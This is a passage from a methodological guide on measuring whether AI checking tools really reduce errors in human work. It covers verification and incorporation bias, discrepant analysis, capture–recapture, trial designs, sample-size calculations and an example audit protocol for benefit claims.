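The correction assumes that doctors decided whom to examine based on the test result alone. That seems doubtful here, since a doctor who orders an invasive examination after a normal test probably has another reason to worry. If so, the disease was rarer among the unexamined patients, and 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

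A second check is especially prone to this bias because researchers measure its performance on cases that the first check missed. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) model a second screening test that follows a negative first one, with values chosen to resemble MRI after mammography. The first test misses 31 of every 100 cancers, and the second finds 22 of those 31, or 71%. If only a tenth of the nine cancers that both tests miss ever come to light, researchers will calculate the second test's detection rate as 22 out of 22.9, or 96%. They would then use 96% for s in the formula for the residual error rate, when the true value is 71%.

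### When only disagreements go to adjudication

Adjudicating every item is expensive, so researchers often adjudicate only those on which two checkers disagree, a method statisticians call *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. This seems efficient, because at least one checker must be wrong on each of those items.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an invented example with 220 people, a new test and an older, imperfect one.

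| New test | Older test | People | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about seven of them. Suppose researchers establish the truth only for the nine disagreements and find that the new test was right in eight. They then replace the older test's result with the truth in those nine cases and assume that all 211 agreements were correct. The new test's agreement with the revised results rises to 99.5%. Its sensitivity calculated from the revised table would be 45 out of 46, or 98%, but it really found 44 of the 51 ill people, or 86%.

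The revision can only improve the apparent agreement, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements with a coin flip would also improve it. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) calls the method biased and unscientific, replying to a claim that it estimates specificity with less bias than a comparison with laboratory cultures does.

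Some researchers still recalculate a test's performance after re-testing disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after researchers re-tested 62 disagreements, 34 of which they could not resolve. *Multicenter Evaluation of the BIOFIRE Blood Culture Identification 2 Panel* takes a better approach. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and published their findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

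Studies that compare software with people can have the same gap. In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, supervisors re-examined images of culture plates where image-analysis software and a technologist had disagreed. They found plates on which the technologist had missed a colony of bacteria, but this review gave them no chance to find colonies that both the technologist and the software had missed.

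The bias is worst for the models that are least useful as a second check, those that repeat the most human errors. In the invented hospital audit above, clinicians made 95 errors in 1,000 cases, and the model was right in 80 of those 95. Suppose the model gave the same wrong answer as the clinicians in the other 15. If the hospital adjudicated only disagreements, it would count 80 clinician errors and conclude that the model had caught all of them. With a model that shared 60 of the 95 errors, the hospital would count only 35 and again conclude that the model had caught them all.

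### When the machine helps decide what counts as an error

*Incorporation bias* arises when the output of the checker under test helps set the reference standard. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 100 errors, and an AI system flags 60 of the errors along with 40 correct reports. A panel that couldn't see the flags would identify every error, but one that could see them would accept half of the false alarms as errors and overlook ten of the 40 errors the AI missed.

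| | Panel works blind | Panel sees the AI's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that the panel confirms | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unflagged errors that the panel finds | 40 | 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 73% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 60% | 80% |

The AI system has not changed, and both of its scores have risen.

In the German study, radiologists could see the software's output at the meeting where they decided which women needed more tests. Biopsies limited the resulting bias, because deference to the software could not make healthy tissue test as cancer. But the panel still decided who had a biopsy. If a low score from the software led the panel to dismiss a radiologist's correct suspicion, the cancer would go uncounted and the software's result would be recorded as a correct negative. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

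Even if adjudicators don't know which checker flagged an item, knowing that every item is a suspected error can bias their judgments. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had a physician on their team judge 30 suspected errors in AI-written medical notes. An AI panel had upheld 21 of them and rejected nine. The physician considered 29 genuine, including all nine that the panel had rejected. An outside clinician judged 16 others, including four that the panel had rejected, and accepted them all. Fox and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether nearly all the suspected errors were real or clinicians tend to accept a flag when asked to check it. Mixing in passages that nobody had flagged would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

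### Checking a random sample of unflagged items

The most direct remedy is to adjudicate some of the items that nobody flagged. In the first worked example, a machine flagged 635 of 10,000 finished items, and 150 of the flags were right. Suppose the organisation doesn't know how many errors remain among the other 9,365 items. It draws 500 of those items at random, mixes them with flagged items, and gives them all to adjudicators who don't know which ones were flagged.

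If the adjudicators find eight errors in the 500, the rate is 1.6%, and 1.6% of 9,365 is about 150 missed errors. The machine's sensitivity is then 150/(150 + 150), or 50%. But with only eight errors, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.7% to 3.1%, which corresponds to 65 to 293 missed errors and a sensitivity of 34% to 70%. A sample of 2,000 with 32 errors would narrow the sensitivity range to roughly 42% to 59%.

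If a sample of 500 items contained no errors, the organisation could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 0.6%, so there could still be up to about 56 missed errors.

Sampling some kinds of item more heavily can make better use of the adjudicators' time. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged items had scores just below the machine's threshold. The organisation could check 500 of those and 500 of the other 8,365. Each error found in the first group would then count as two in the estimate, and each error found in the second as about 17. Alonzo describes this as inverse probability weighting, because each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. It has a drawback. The second group contains the errors the machine was most confident about, including many that people also miss, and finding one more or one fewer of them would change the estimate by about 17.

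When two checkers have examined every item, the sample should come from the items on which they agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a method for studies that adjudicate all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The method doesn't require the checkers' errors to be unrelated. The FDA also considers it essential to check some of the agreements, and says that the adjudication must be a true reference standard.

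Rechecking a random sample of unflagged items is practical for documents and code, where each extra check takes only time. It would also have let Topff and colleagues estimate the sensitivity of their chest X-ray software, which left 19,815 X-rays unflagged. It is not practical for cancer screening, because no doctor would take biopsies from a random sample of women with normal mammograms.

### Waiting for errors to surface

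Some missed errors show up later, when a patient returns with an interval cancer, an applicant appeals against a refused claim, or a program crashes. These events are especially useful because they don't depend on either checker's opinion.

Errors that every checker missed can take a long time to discover. Ringham and colleagues cite a screening trial with 335 known cancers, 81 of which both tests had missed. The researchers learned of those 81 only because they had planned to follow patients for longer than the usual year. If they had stopped after a year, a test that found 200 of the cancers would have appeared to have a sensitivity of 79% instead of 60%. Waiting longer can make sensitivity look too low, because some of the later cancers will have started to grow after the screening.

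Later events also reveal some kinds of error more readily than others. Bugs in functions that customers use every day cause trouble sooner than bugs in emergency routines, which may go unnoticed for years. A family has reason to complain if its benefit is too low but not if it is too high, so an office that counted only complaints could conclude that a new checker had halved its errors when the checker had halved only the underpayments.

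### Planting errors

Researchers who insert errors themselves know exactly how many there are. Airports do this during normal screening, with software that adds fake images of guns, knives or explosives to the X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the security officer stops the bag. The officer learns immediately afterwards that the threat was fake. This lets the airport measure the detection rate under ordinary conditions, which it could never do with real bombs because there are so few.

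That rate applies only to the threats in the image library. Officers may come to recognise pictures they have seen before, and a smuggler may use something the library lacks. Regularly seeing fictitious threats may also make officers more alert. That is good for safety, but an organisation that plants errors for one month to test its staff will measure how they perform when they are more alert than usual.

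In written work, the main doubt is whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. The checker in *To Err Is Human*, which found 60% of planted mistakes, raised an average of 4.7 flags per published paper. If 83% of these flags were correct, it found 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If it also finds 60% of natural mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. The average would be 9.7 if it finds 40% of them, or 4.9 if it finds 80%. We can't tell from the study's data which estimate is closest, because nobody looked for natural mistakes that the checker had missed.

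Test material written to cause errors may cause fewer of them than ordinary conversation does. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 medical consultations containing the kinds of details that AI note-writers tend to get wrong. The AI products made at least one confirmed error in 18% of their notes on these consultations, compared with 43% of their notes on recorded consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients.

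As a partial safeguard, an office could collect mistakes that surfaced through appeals or audits and insert the same kinds, in the same proportions, into correct files. This still leaves out the kinds of error that have never surfaced.

### Estimating hidden errors from the overlap between checkers

*Capture–recapture* is meant to estimate the number of missed errors without anyone having to review the unflagged items. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, they infer that they had marked about half of the fish in the lake.

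With two checkers, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of errors that each one finds, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. If the checkers' errors are unrelated, the second checker should find the same share of the first checker's errors as of all errors, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. Rearranging gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose there are 100 errors and each of two checkers finds 60. If their misses are unrelated, 36 errors will be on both lists, and the formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, the correct total. If some errors are easy for both and others hard for both, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

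| Errors that both find | Errors that at least one finds | Estimated total | Estimated undetected errors | Actual undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| 54 | 66 | 67 | 1 | 34 |

A larger overlap between the errors the checkers find makes their work look more complete. With an overlap of 45, they would conclude that they had missed five errors when they had actually missed 25.

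Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after reviewers inspect a document or program, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimate can help a team decide whether to inspect the work again, which is its intended use in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). But *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) found that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes it underestimate the remaining faults. The paper proposes a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

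Two sets of results from earlier sections allow a test because the total in each is known from another source. Two radiologists read the Copenhagen mammograms, and Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewed Song's set of 150 planted errors.

| | Copenhagen radiologists | Claude and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known total | 578 | 150 |
| Found by the first checker | 379 | 56 |
| Found by the second checker | 356 | 64 |
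| Found by both | At least 301 | 35 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of the total | At most 448 | 102 |
| Estimated number that both missed | At most 14 | 17 |
| Actual number that both missed | At least 144 | 65 |

The formula would have missed at least nine in ten of the undetected cancers and about three quarters of the undetected planted errors. Some of the cancers were probably invisible at the time, so the radiologists weren't to blame for missing those, but the estimate would still have been too low. The method is still useful as a rough minimum. If two checkers tend to miss the same items and the formula gives an estimate of 40 remaining errors, there are probably more than 40. With three or more checkers, statisticians can allow for a link between particular pairs, but they still have to assume something about the errors that everyone misses.

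Latent-class models attempt something similar with a more complex method. They treat the true status of each item as unknown and estimate the error rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the observed pattern of flags. *The estimation of sensitivity and specificity in colorectal cancer screening methods* used one to assess three bowel cancer tests when people with negative results had no follow-up.

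The usual latent class model assumes that checkers' verdicts are independent of each other once we know whether an item is wrong. Two checkers produce four patterns of flags, which give three independent counts, too few to estimate five unknowns (one error rate, two sensitivities and two specificities). Three checkers give seven independent counts for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but leaves no spare data to test the assumption.

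The model can undercount errors when this assumption is wrong. Suppose 1,000 items contain 100 errors, 40 of which none of the three checkers can detect. Each checker independently finds 80% of the other 60. The model will estimate that there are 60 errors and that each checker has a sensitivity of 80%, when each found only 48 of the 100. More data would not reveal the mistake, because a set with only 60 errors would produce the same flags. The FDA warns that different models can fit the data equally well and give very different answers, and it recommends reporting the results of several.

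Another way to prove that AI checkers share some errors is to test them on opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. In their illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the test proves a shared error rate of at least 6%.

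The test doesn't detect the other four errors, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one gives consistent answers. Models that rarely contradict themselves make almost all their errors this way. A low score on this test may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or only that each is consistent.

### What the flagged items alone can show

Researchers who can't check unflagged items can still compare two procedures. If the two examine the same items, the unknown total number of errors is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio of their sensitivities:

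sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B = errors found by A / errors found by B

In the German study, the ratio is 115/105, or about 1.10, however many cancers all three readers missed.

| Cancers that nobody flagged | Sensitivity, two radiologists | Sensitivity, two radiologists and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 100% | 1.10 |
| 35 | 70% | 77% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 49% | 53% | 1.10 |

The number of extra cancers found with the software is also ten whichever row is true, but the residual error rate and the share of missed errors that the software removed depend on the row. A sensitivity ratio of 1.10 could mean a rise from 50% to 55%, which cuts missed errors by a tenth, or from 90% to 99%, which cuts them by nine tenths.

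*Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) discusses the problem of comparing two tests when nobody verifies the people who are negative on both. Coibion et al. (1994) faced this problem in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, because they could not justify biopsies for women with normal cervical screening results. They instead reported each test's detection rate and the ratio of the two sensitivities.

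The ratio also works when each procedure examines a different group of items, as in a randomised trial, but only if errors are equally common in both groups. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) credits Schatzkin and colleagues with this result and describes a trial that may not have met this condition. The trial compared cervical samples that women took themselves with samples taken by a health professional. More women dropped out of the second group, and those who dropped out may have been at higher risk. If so, the test on the professionals' samples had fewer cases to find and looked less sensitive than it was.

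They solve this by giving everyone who tests positive on one test the other test as well. Suppose test A finds 80 of 100 cases, test B finds 60, and both find 50. In the group that had B first, A confirms 50 of B's 60 cases, or 83%. In the group that had A first, B confirms 50 of A's 80 cases, or 62.5%. Dividing 83% by 62.5% gives 1.33, the same as 80/60. Each percentage uses only cases from its own group, so it no longer matters if one group had fewer cases. An office could do the same by running its AI checker on the errors that people found and having people check the errors that the AI found, with the first result hidden each time.

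### When experts disagree about what an error is

All of these methods assume that an adjudicator can recognise an error. A biopsy or a failed test usually settles whether there was one, but it takes judgement to decide whether a medical note left out something important or whether a treatment was appropriate.

Even a few adjudicator mistakes matter when real errors are rare. If the adjudicators find all eight errors in the sample of 500 unflagged items but also wrongly mark 1% of the correct items as errors, they will report about 13 errors. Scaled up, the estimate of missed errors rises from 150 to about 240, and the machine's estimated sensitivity falls from 50% to 38%. A second adjudicator who independently reviews each suspected error would remove many of these mistakes.

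Disagreement about standards is harder to remove. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of their sampled AI-written notes contained a confirmed error, depending on the standard the reviewers applied. Even under the same strict instructions, one AI model found an error in 27.8% of the notes and another in 54.8%. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which two people scored 220 emergency department notes on a common quality scale, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

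If there is no agreed reference standard, the FDA advises researchers to report how often the new test agrees with the old one and not to call the result sensitivity or specificity. A buyer can learn little from agreement alone, because software that is better than the experts who set the standard will often disagree with them, as will software that is worse. Agreement also changes with the mix of items. In the FDA's example, the new test agrees with 91% of the older test's positive results when 23% of people are ill, but with only 77% when 7% are ill, although neither test has changed.

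An AI's error rate is easier to interpret when human work is judged by the same standard. Fox and colleagues mention a comparison by a company that sells AI note-writing software, in which reviewers found invented statements in 31% of the AI's notes and in 20% of notes that physicians had written for the same visits. The physicians' rate suggests either that they invent a good deal or that the reviewers were strict. In both cases, the 11-point gap is more informative than either rate alone.

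But changing the standard can alter how checkers compare as well as their rates. Under the strict instructions, the share of suspected errors that the reviewers confirmed was 4.5 times as high for one of the three AI products as for another. Under the lenient instructions, the highest share was 1.2 times the lowest, and two of the products swapped ranks. An organisation choosing between checkers would therefore need to define what counts as an error before it sees any results, then test whether it would choose the same checker under a stricter or looser definition.

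## Designing a comparison that can show a real reduction

Once an organisation has defined an error and found a way to count the ones that every checker missed, it has to choose what to compare AI-assisted work with. If it chooses the work people do now, any fall in errors may not be due to the machine. People who get the machine's flags also look at the work again and may spend longer on it, and either change could remove errors on its own.

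### Whom to compare

Suppose an office divides 50,000 similar items at random among five ways of checking, with these invented results:

| Who checks 10,000 items | Items still wrong |
|---|---|
| One person | 300 |
| One person with extra time for a second look | 240 |
| Two people, separately | 210 |
| One person with AI | 200 |
| AI alone, with nobody reviewing its verdict | 230 |

A study that compared only one person working alone with one person using AI would report that AI removed 100 errors, a third of the total. But a second look by the same person would have removed 60 of those, so only 40 are due to the AI. Two people did almost as well as one person with AI, and chance could easily explain the difference of ten errors. The AI might still be the better purchase if it costs less than a second person, but the benefit would then be a saving rather than a reduction in errors.

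The last row shows what the person contributes. AI alone left 230 errors and a person using it left 200, so the person removed another 30. If AI alone had left 180, the person would have made the result worse. Without that row, a study would report the same fall from 300 to 200 in both cases.

An AI-alone group is easy to add because the software can run on the same items without anyone acting on its verdicts. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) show how to compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone when a study gives AI recommendations for a random selection of cases. They applied the method to a judge's decisions on cash bail and found that the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate.

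The equal-time group matters most when AI makes people slower. In the court experiment by Worledge and colleagues, students with the assistant were faster and more accurate, so extra time can't explain their gain. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with and without the tool, so extra time is unlikely to explain the higher ratings. It could have contributed to the gains in the earlier study at the same clinics.

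### How to assign the work

Researchers also have to decide who uses the AI, on which items and when.

| Design | What happens | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Everyone starts using AI on the same date | Anything else that changed around that date |
| Same reader, without and then with AI | Each person judges an item, sees the AI's verdict and may revise | The effect of a second look |
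| Crossover with a washout period | Each person judges the same items with and without AI, weeks apart | Remembered items, and habits that outlast the gap |
| Many readers, many items | Several people judge one set of items, usually with and without AI | Results that depend on a few readers, and unusual conduct in a test |
| Random assignment by item | A computer decides for each item whether the person sees the AI's verdict | Habits that carry over from items with AI to items without it |
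| Random assignment by worker | Each person has AI for all items or none | Differences between workers, and colleagues who share results |
| Random assignment by site | Each office has AI or does not | Differences between a small number of offices |
| Stepped introduction | Workers or offices start on randomly chosen dates | Other changes that happen as AI use spreads |

A before-and-after comparison can mislead even if nothing else changes. Suppose an office's measured error rate varies by chance between 2% and 4%, and managers buy software after a 4% year. They can expect about 3% the next year even if the software does nothing.

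A crossover study compares each person's work with and without AI, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Half the participants should start with AI and half without it, so that practice helps both conditions equally. The data-cleaning experiment in which everyone used the spreadsheet first lacked this safeguard. A washout of several weeks between conditions gives people time to forget individual X-rays, but it may not undo what they learned from the software.

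Radiology researchers often ask many radiologists to judge the same set of images. If ten radiologists each read 200 scans, the study has 2,000 readings but only ten radiologists. If AI assistance helps three of them a lot and the other seven not at all, another ten might show no benefit. The analysis therefore has to allow for differences between radiologists as well as between scans.

Random assignment by item is efficient because every worker provides results both with and without AI. But people may come to rely on the AI differently as they use it more. Suppose AI improves accuracy by five percentage points when people first use it, but by only one point once they have it for every item and trust it too much. People who have it for half of their items might gain three points. The trial would then overstate the benefit of full adoption by two points.

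*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows mathematically that this design gives biased results if people grow too trusting, tire of alerts, or gradually learn when to trust the algorithm. Its models are deliberately simple and assume a fixed algorithm that makes one recommendation per case. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in its review dealt with changes from repeated use.

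Randomising twice can detect such carry-over. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot for patients, first randomly assigned two thirds of the physicians to an exposed group, then randomly gave half of those physicians' patients access to the chatbot. No patient of the other physicians had access. If patients without the chatbot fare differently with exposed physicians than with unexposed ones, experience with AI-assisted patients has probably changed how the exposed physicians work.

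Wang and Baiocchi propose a more ambitious design, a stepped "double wedge". Some workers always have AI and some never do. Others start at randomly chosen times, and still others have it from the beginning and lose it at randomly chosen times. Suppose these are the error rates in month six:

| Workers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 3.0% |
| Have just started using AI | 2.0% |
| Have used AI throughout | 2.6% |
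| Have just lost AI after using it throughout | 3.4% |

AI at first reduces the error rate by 1.0 percentage point, but habit adds back 0.6, which leaves a lasting reduction of 0.4. People who lose the AI have an error rate 0.4 points higher than those who never had it, a sign that they have lost skill. An ordinary trial would report only the lasting reduction, so the office would not learn that better training might recover some of the 0.6 points lost to habit. The error rates can't show whether people began to trust the AI too much or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them as well.

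The double wedge needs a large workforce. With six periods it has 12 schedules, so even 60 workers would provide only five for each. If an office mainly wants to know the lasting effect, random assignment by worker makes better use of its staff.

### When the groups mix or the test changes people

*Contamination* occurs when people in the comparison group benefit from the AI. To limit this, Agweyu and colleagues assigned the tool by clinician rather than by patient, since clinicians can't forget the tool's advice when they see their next patient. Even so, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and the researchers excluded them. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, and clinicians at the same clinic could talk to each other. Contamination tends to make the groups more alike, which hides a real effect.

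Participants can now also contaminate a study by using a chatbot on their own phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring AI use in both groups and keeping the same model version throughout. It also advises researchers to randomise whole teams if team members are likely to influence each other. Worledge and colleagues put the two groups of students in separate rooms and did not tell either group about the other's conditions.

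Even a well-separated experiment may not predict how people perform in daily work. Participants know that someone will mark their answers, and they may see far more errors than usual. They also have no queue of angry claimants and no appeals to worry about. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that participants in laboratory studies are often non-experts acting as professionals. It also treats experimental design as a possible cause of bias in people's decisions, which is a reason to test the system in the form people will use.

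### Comparing the same items twice

When the same items go through two procedures, most get the same result both times and don't help show which procedure is better. The useful ones are the *discordant pairs*, where one procedure is right and the other is wrong. For example, if two groups of caseworkers process copies of the same 2,000 claims, one group with AI and one without, the comparison depends on the claims that only one group gets right.

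| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 1,860 | 20 | 1,880 |
| Wrong without AI | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Total | 1,905 | 95 | 2,000 |

*McNemar's test* compares the 45 claims that were wrong only without AI with the 20 that were wrong only with it. If AI made no difference, these two numbers would differ only by chance. With b and c for the two numbers, the test statistic is

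(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 20)² / (45 + 20) = 9.6

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9.6 or more about 0.2%. If the 120 and 95 errors had come from two separate sets of 2,000 claims, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Pairing makes a real difference easier to detect because both groups check the same hard claims.

The discordant pairs also show how the total fell. Errors could have dropped from 120 to 95 because AI prevented 95 errors and caused 70 others, with 25 claims wrong both times. The test statistic would then be only 3.8, and the office would have to explain far more new errors.

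An office can easily create pairs by comparing each claim before and after the AI's check. However, this comparison leaves out the effect of people being less careful because they expect the AI to catch mistakes, since any extra errors this causes are already there before the AI's check.

### How many items a study needs

If each group handles different items, the number needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level is about

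n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Because the formula divides by the square of their difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

| Fall in error rate | Items per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. That would raise the required sample size from 17,300 to about 29,400.

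These numbers assume that every item is independent, but a careless worker's errors come in clusters. Statisticians multiply the sample by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, m is the number of items per worker. The *intracluster correlation* (ICC) measures how much more alike one worker's results are than results from different workers. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056.

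With the same values, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 26,000 items and 288 workers per group. If each worker handled 1,000 items, the design effect would be 6.6, and each group would still need about 114 workers. Each group would need at least about 97 workers however many items they handled, so an office with 40 caseworkers can't detect such a small change this way. It could gain some precision by adjusting for each worker's pre-trial error rate.

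### Better, or not much worse

A *superiority* trial tests whether AI reduces errors, whereas a non-inferiority trial, like MASAI, tests only whether it is not much worse. Researchers set the largest acceptable increase in errors, called the margin, before they see the results. With a margin of 0.3 percentage points, they would interpret confidence intervals like this:

| 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate | Conclusion |
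|---|---|
| −0.8 to −0.1 points | AI reduces errors |
| −0.4 to +0.2 points | AI is not much worse and may be better |
| −0.5 to +0.6 points | Inconclusive |
| +0.4 to +0.9 points | AI is unacceptably worse |

The margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do and what the organisation gains in return. It should also be well below the benefit of whatever the AI replaces. In the five-way comparison above, one person left 3.0% of items wrong and two people left 2.1%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. If an office wanted AI to replace the second person and chose a margin of one percentage point, it could remove that person without adding AI and still be within the margin.

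Contamination and careless data collection make the groups look alike. This hides a benefit in a superiority trial, but it is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because it helps a bad tool pass. An organisation adding AI to existing human work has a new cost to justify, so it normally needs to show superiority.

### Which results to choose in advance

A study that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference if AI changes nothing. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome before they start and list the others:

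- The main outcome is normally the residual error rate, with errors also counted by type and severity.
- False alarms and introduced errors show what the reduction cost.
- Time should include the minutes people spend dismissing flags and any delay for the person waiting for a decision.
- Accuracy on items the machine gets wrong shows whether people still catch its mistakes. To measure this, the software must also run silently in the comparison group, so that researchers can compare people with and without AI on the same kinds of machine error.

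Many organisations report the share of the AI's flags that their staff accept. This isn't an error rate, because the share can be the same whether the accepted flags corrected many errors or none.

How often staff agree with the AI doesn't measure the error rate, because staff who approve every verdict without reading it agree 100% of the time, however many of those verdicts are wrong.

### What a simulation can add

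A simulation can help an office decide which comparison is worth paying for. In the simulation of food-assistance payments, Chohlas-Wood also tested risk scores, a statistical model's estimates of which cases probably contain an error. Risk scores brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below the 6% threshold, AI flags brought 19, and the two together brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination could both reach the threshold, review with risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

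That cost advantage depends partly on assumed review times and correction rates. Reviewers without a flag are assumed to take ten minutes to check one part of a case and to have a 50% chance of correcting its errors, compared with five minutes and 80% for a flagged error. When Chohlas-Wood varied these values, the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions, so a pilot doesn't need to measure review times very precisely. The result for AI alone depended much more on which errors leave a trace in the file, so a pilot should measure that first.

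The simulation did not account for caseworkers checking less carefully when they have AI help, or for new errors that using AI causes, so only a test with real caseworkers can measure these effects. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments of real cases, then running pilots that also measure delays, requests for documents and whether people get the right benefit.

### Measurement after adoption

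Before launch, an organisation can run a silent trial, in which the software processes live work but nobody sees its output. This shows how many flags to expect and how many human errors the software would catch, without any risk to clients, but it can't show how people will respond to the flags. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to secure the right to a silent trial in the purchase contract, along with access to the logs needed for a paired-error audit.

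After launch, everyone works with the AI, so the organisation has no comparison group. It can restore one by switching the AI off for randomly chosen workers for a few weeks. These workers may have lost skill, so the organisation should also compare their error rate with the rate before launch. Where a period without AI would put people at risk, staff can record their own verdict on a random sample of items before they see the AI's.

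The organisation also has to repeat the audit after each major model update. Amoei and colleagues want named people to be responsible for ordering the audit and able to pause the tool. They would treat a rise in shared errors between updates, or a fall in the number of clinicians' errors the model catches, as a warning.

Readers can judge a trial only if its report describes the AI and how people used it. Two general guidelines for trials appeared in 2025. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) covers the plan researchers write beforehand and has 34 items, according to NDORMS, an Oxford University department that helped develop it. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) covers the final report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. EQUATOR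 Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* lists new versions for non-inferiority trials as still in preparation.

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, assessed 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI, the 2020 extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline to trials of AI. Only 17 gave all the required details about the model version, including whether it changed during the trial, and only 27 fully reported the AI's errors or explained why they had not been analysed. Nine included a statement that the trial had followed CONSORT-AI. The guideline doesn't cover a language model's standing instructions or settings, which can greatly change its answers, so researchers should report those as well.

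### A protocol for 50,000 benefit claims a year

Suppose an office has 50 caseworkers who each decide about 1,000 claims a year, and about 6% of finished claims are decided wrongly. The office is considering an AI system that checks each decision before payment. The caseworker sees any flags and chooses whether to change the decision. The numbers below are assumptions that a real office would replace with its own.

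1. *Define the errors.* A claim is wrong if the monthly payment is off by more than $50 or the person should have received a different decision on eligibility. (The American food-assistance programme used a similar tolerance, $56, in 2024.) A serious error is a wrongful refusal or a payment that is off by more than $300. The office publishes these definitions and its planned analysis before the trial.

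2. *Run the AI silently for three months.* Adjudicators re-examine 600 randomly chosen finished claims, 12 from each caseworker, and can expect to find about 36 errors. To cut the error rate from 6% to 4%, the AI must flag at least a third of the errors, even if caseworkers correct every error it flags. If it flagged six or fewer of the 36, its true share is very probably below a third, and the office should stop there.

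3. *Divide the caseworkers at random for nine months.* The 25 in one group see the AI's flags. The other 25 take a second look at their own decisions and get as much extra time per claim as the AI group spends on flags. If the office could afford to have a colleague do the second look, it should use that as the comparison instead. A computer sends new claims to caseworkers at random so that neither group gets harder ones. The AI also runs silently on the second group's claims, and the supplier doesn't change the model during the trial. Caseworkers don't discuss claims with the other group or use other AI tools on them.

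4. *Count the errors that remain.* The first three of the nine months give people time to form habits. From the last six, adjudicators re-examine 120 random finished claims per caseworker, or 3,000 per group, flagged or not. They read the file again and contact the claimant, as state auditors do for food assistance, without knowing who had AI or what it flagged. A second adjudicator independently reviews each suspected error. The sample includes refused claims, because a sample of people who receive benefits would miss everyone whom the office wrongly turned away.

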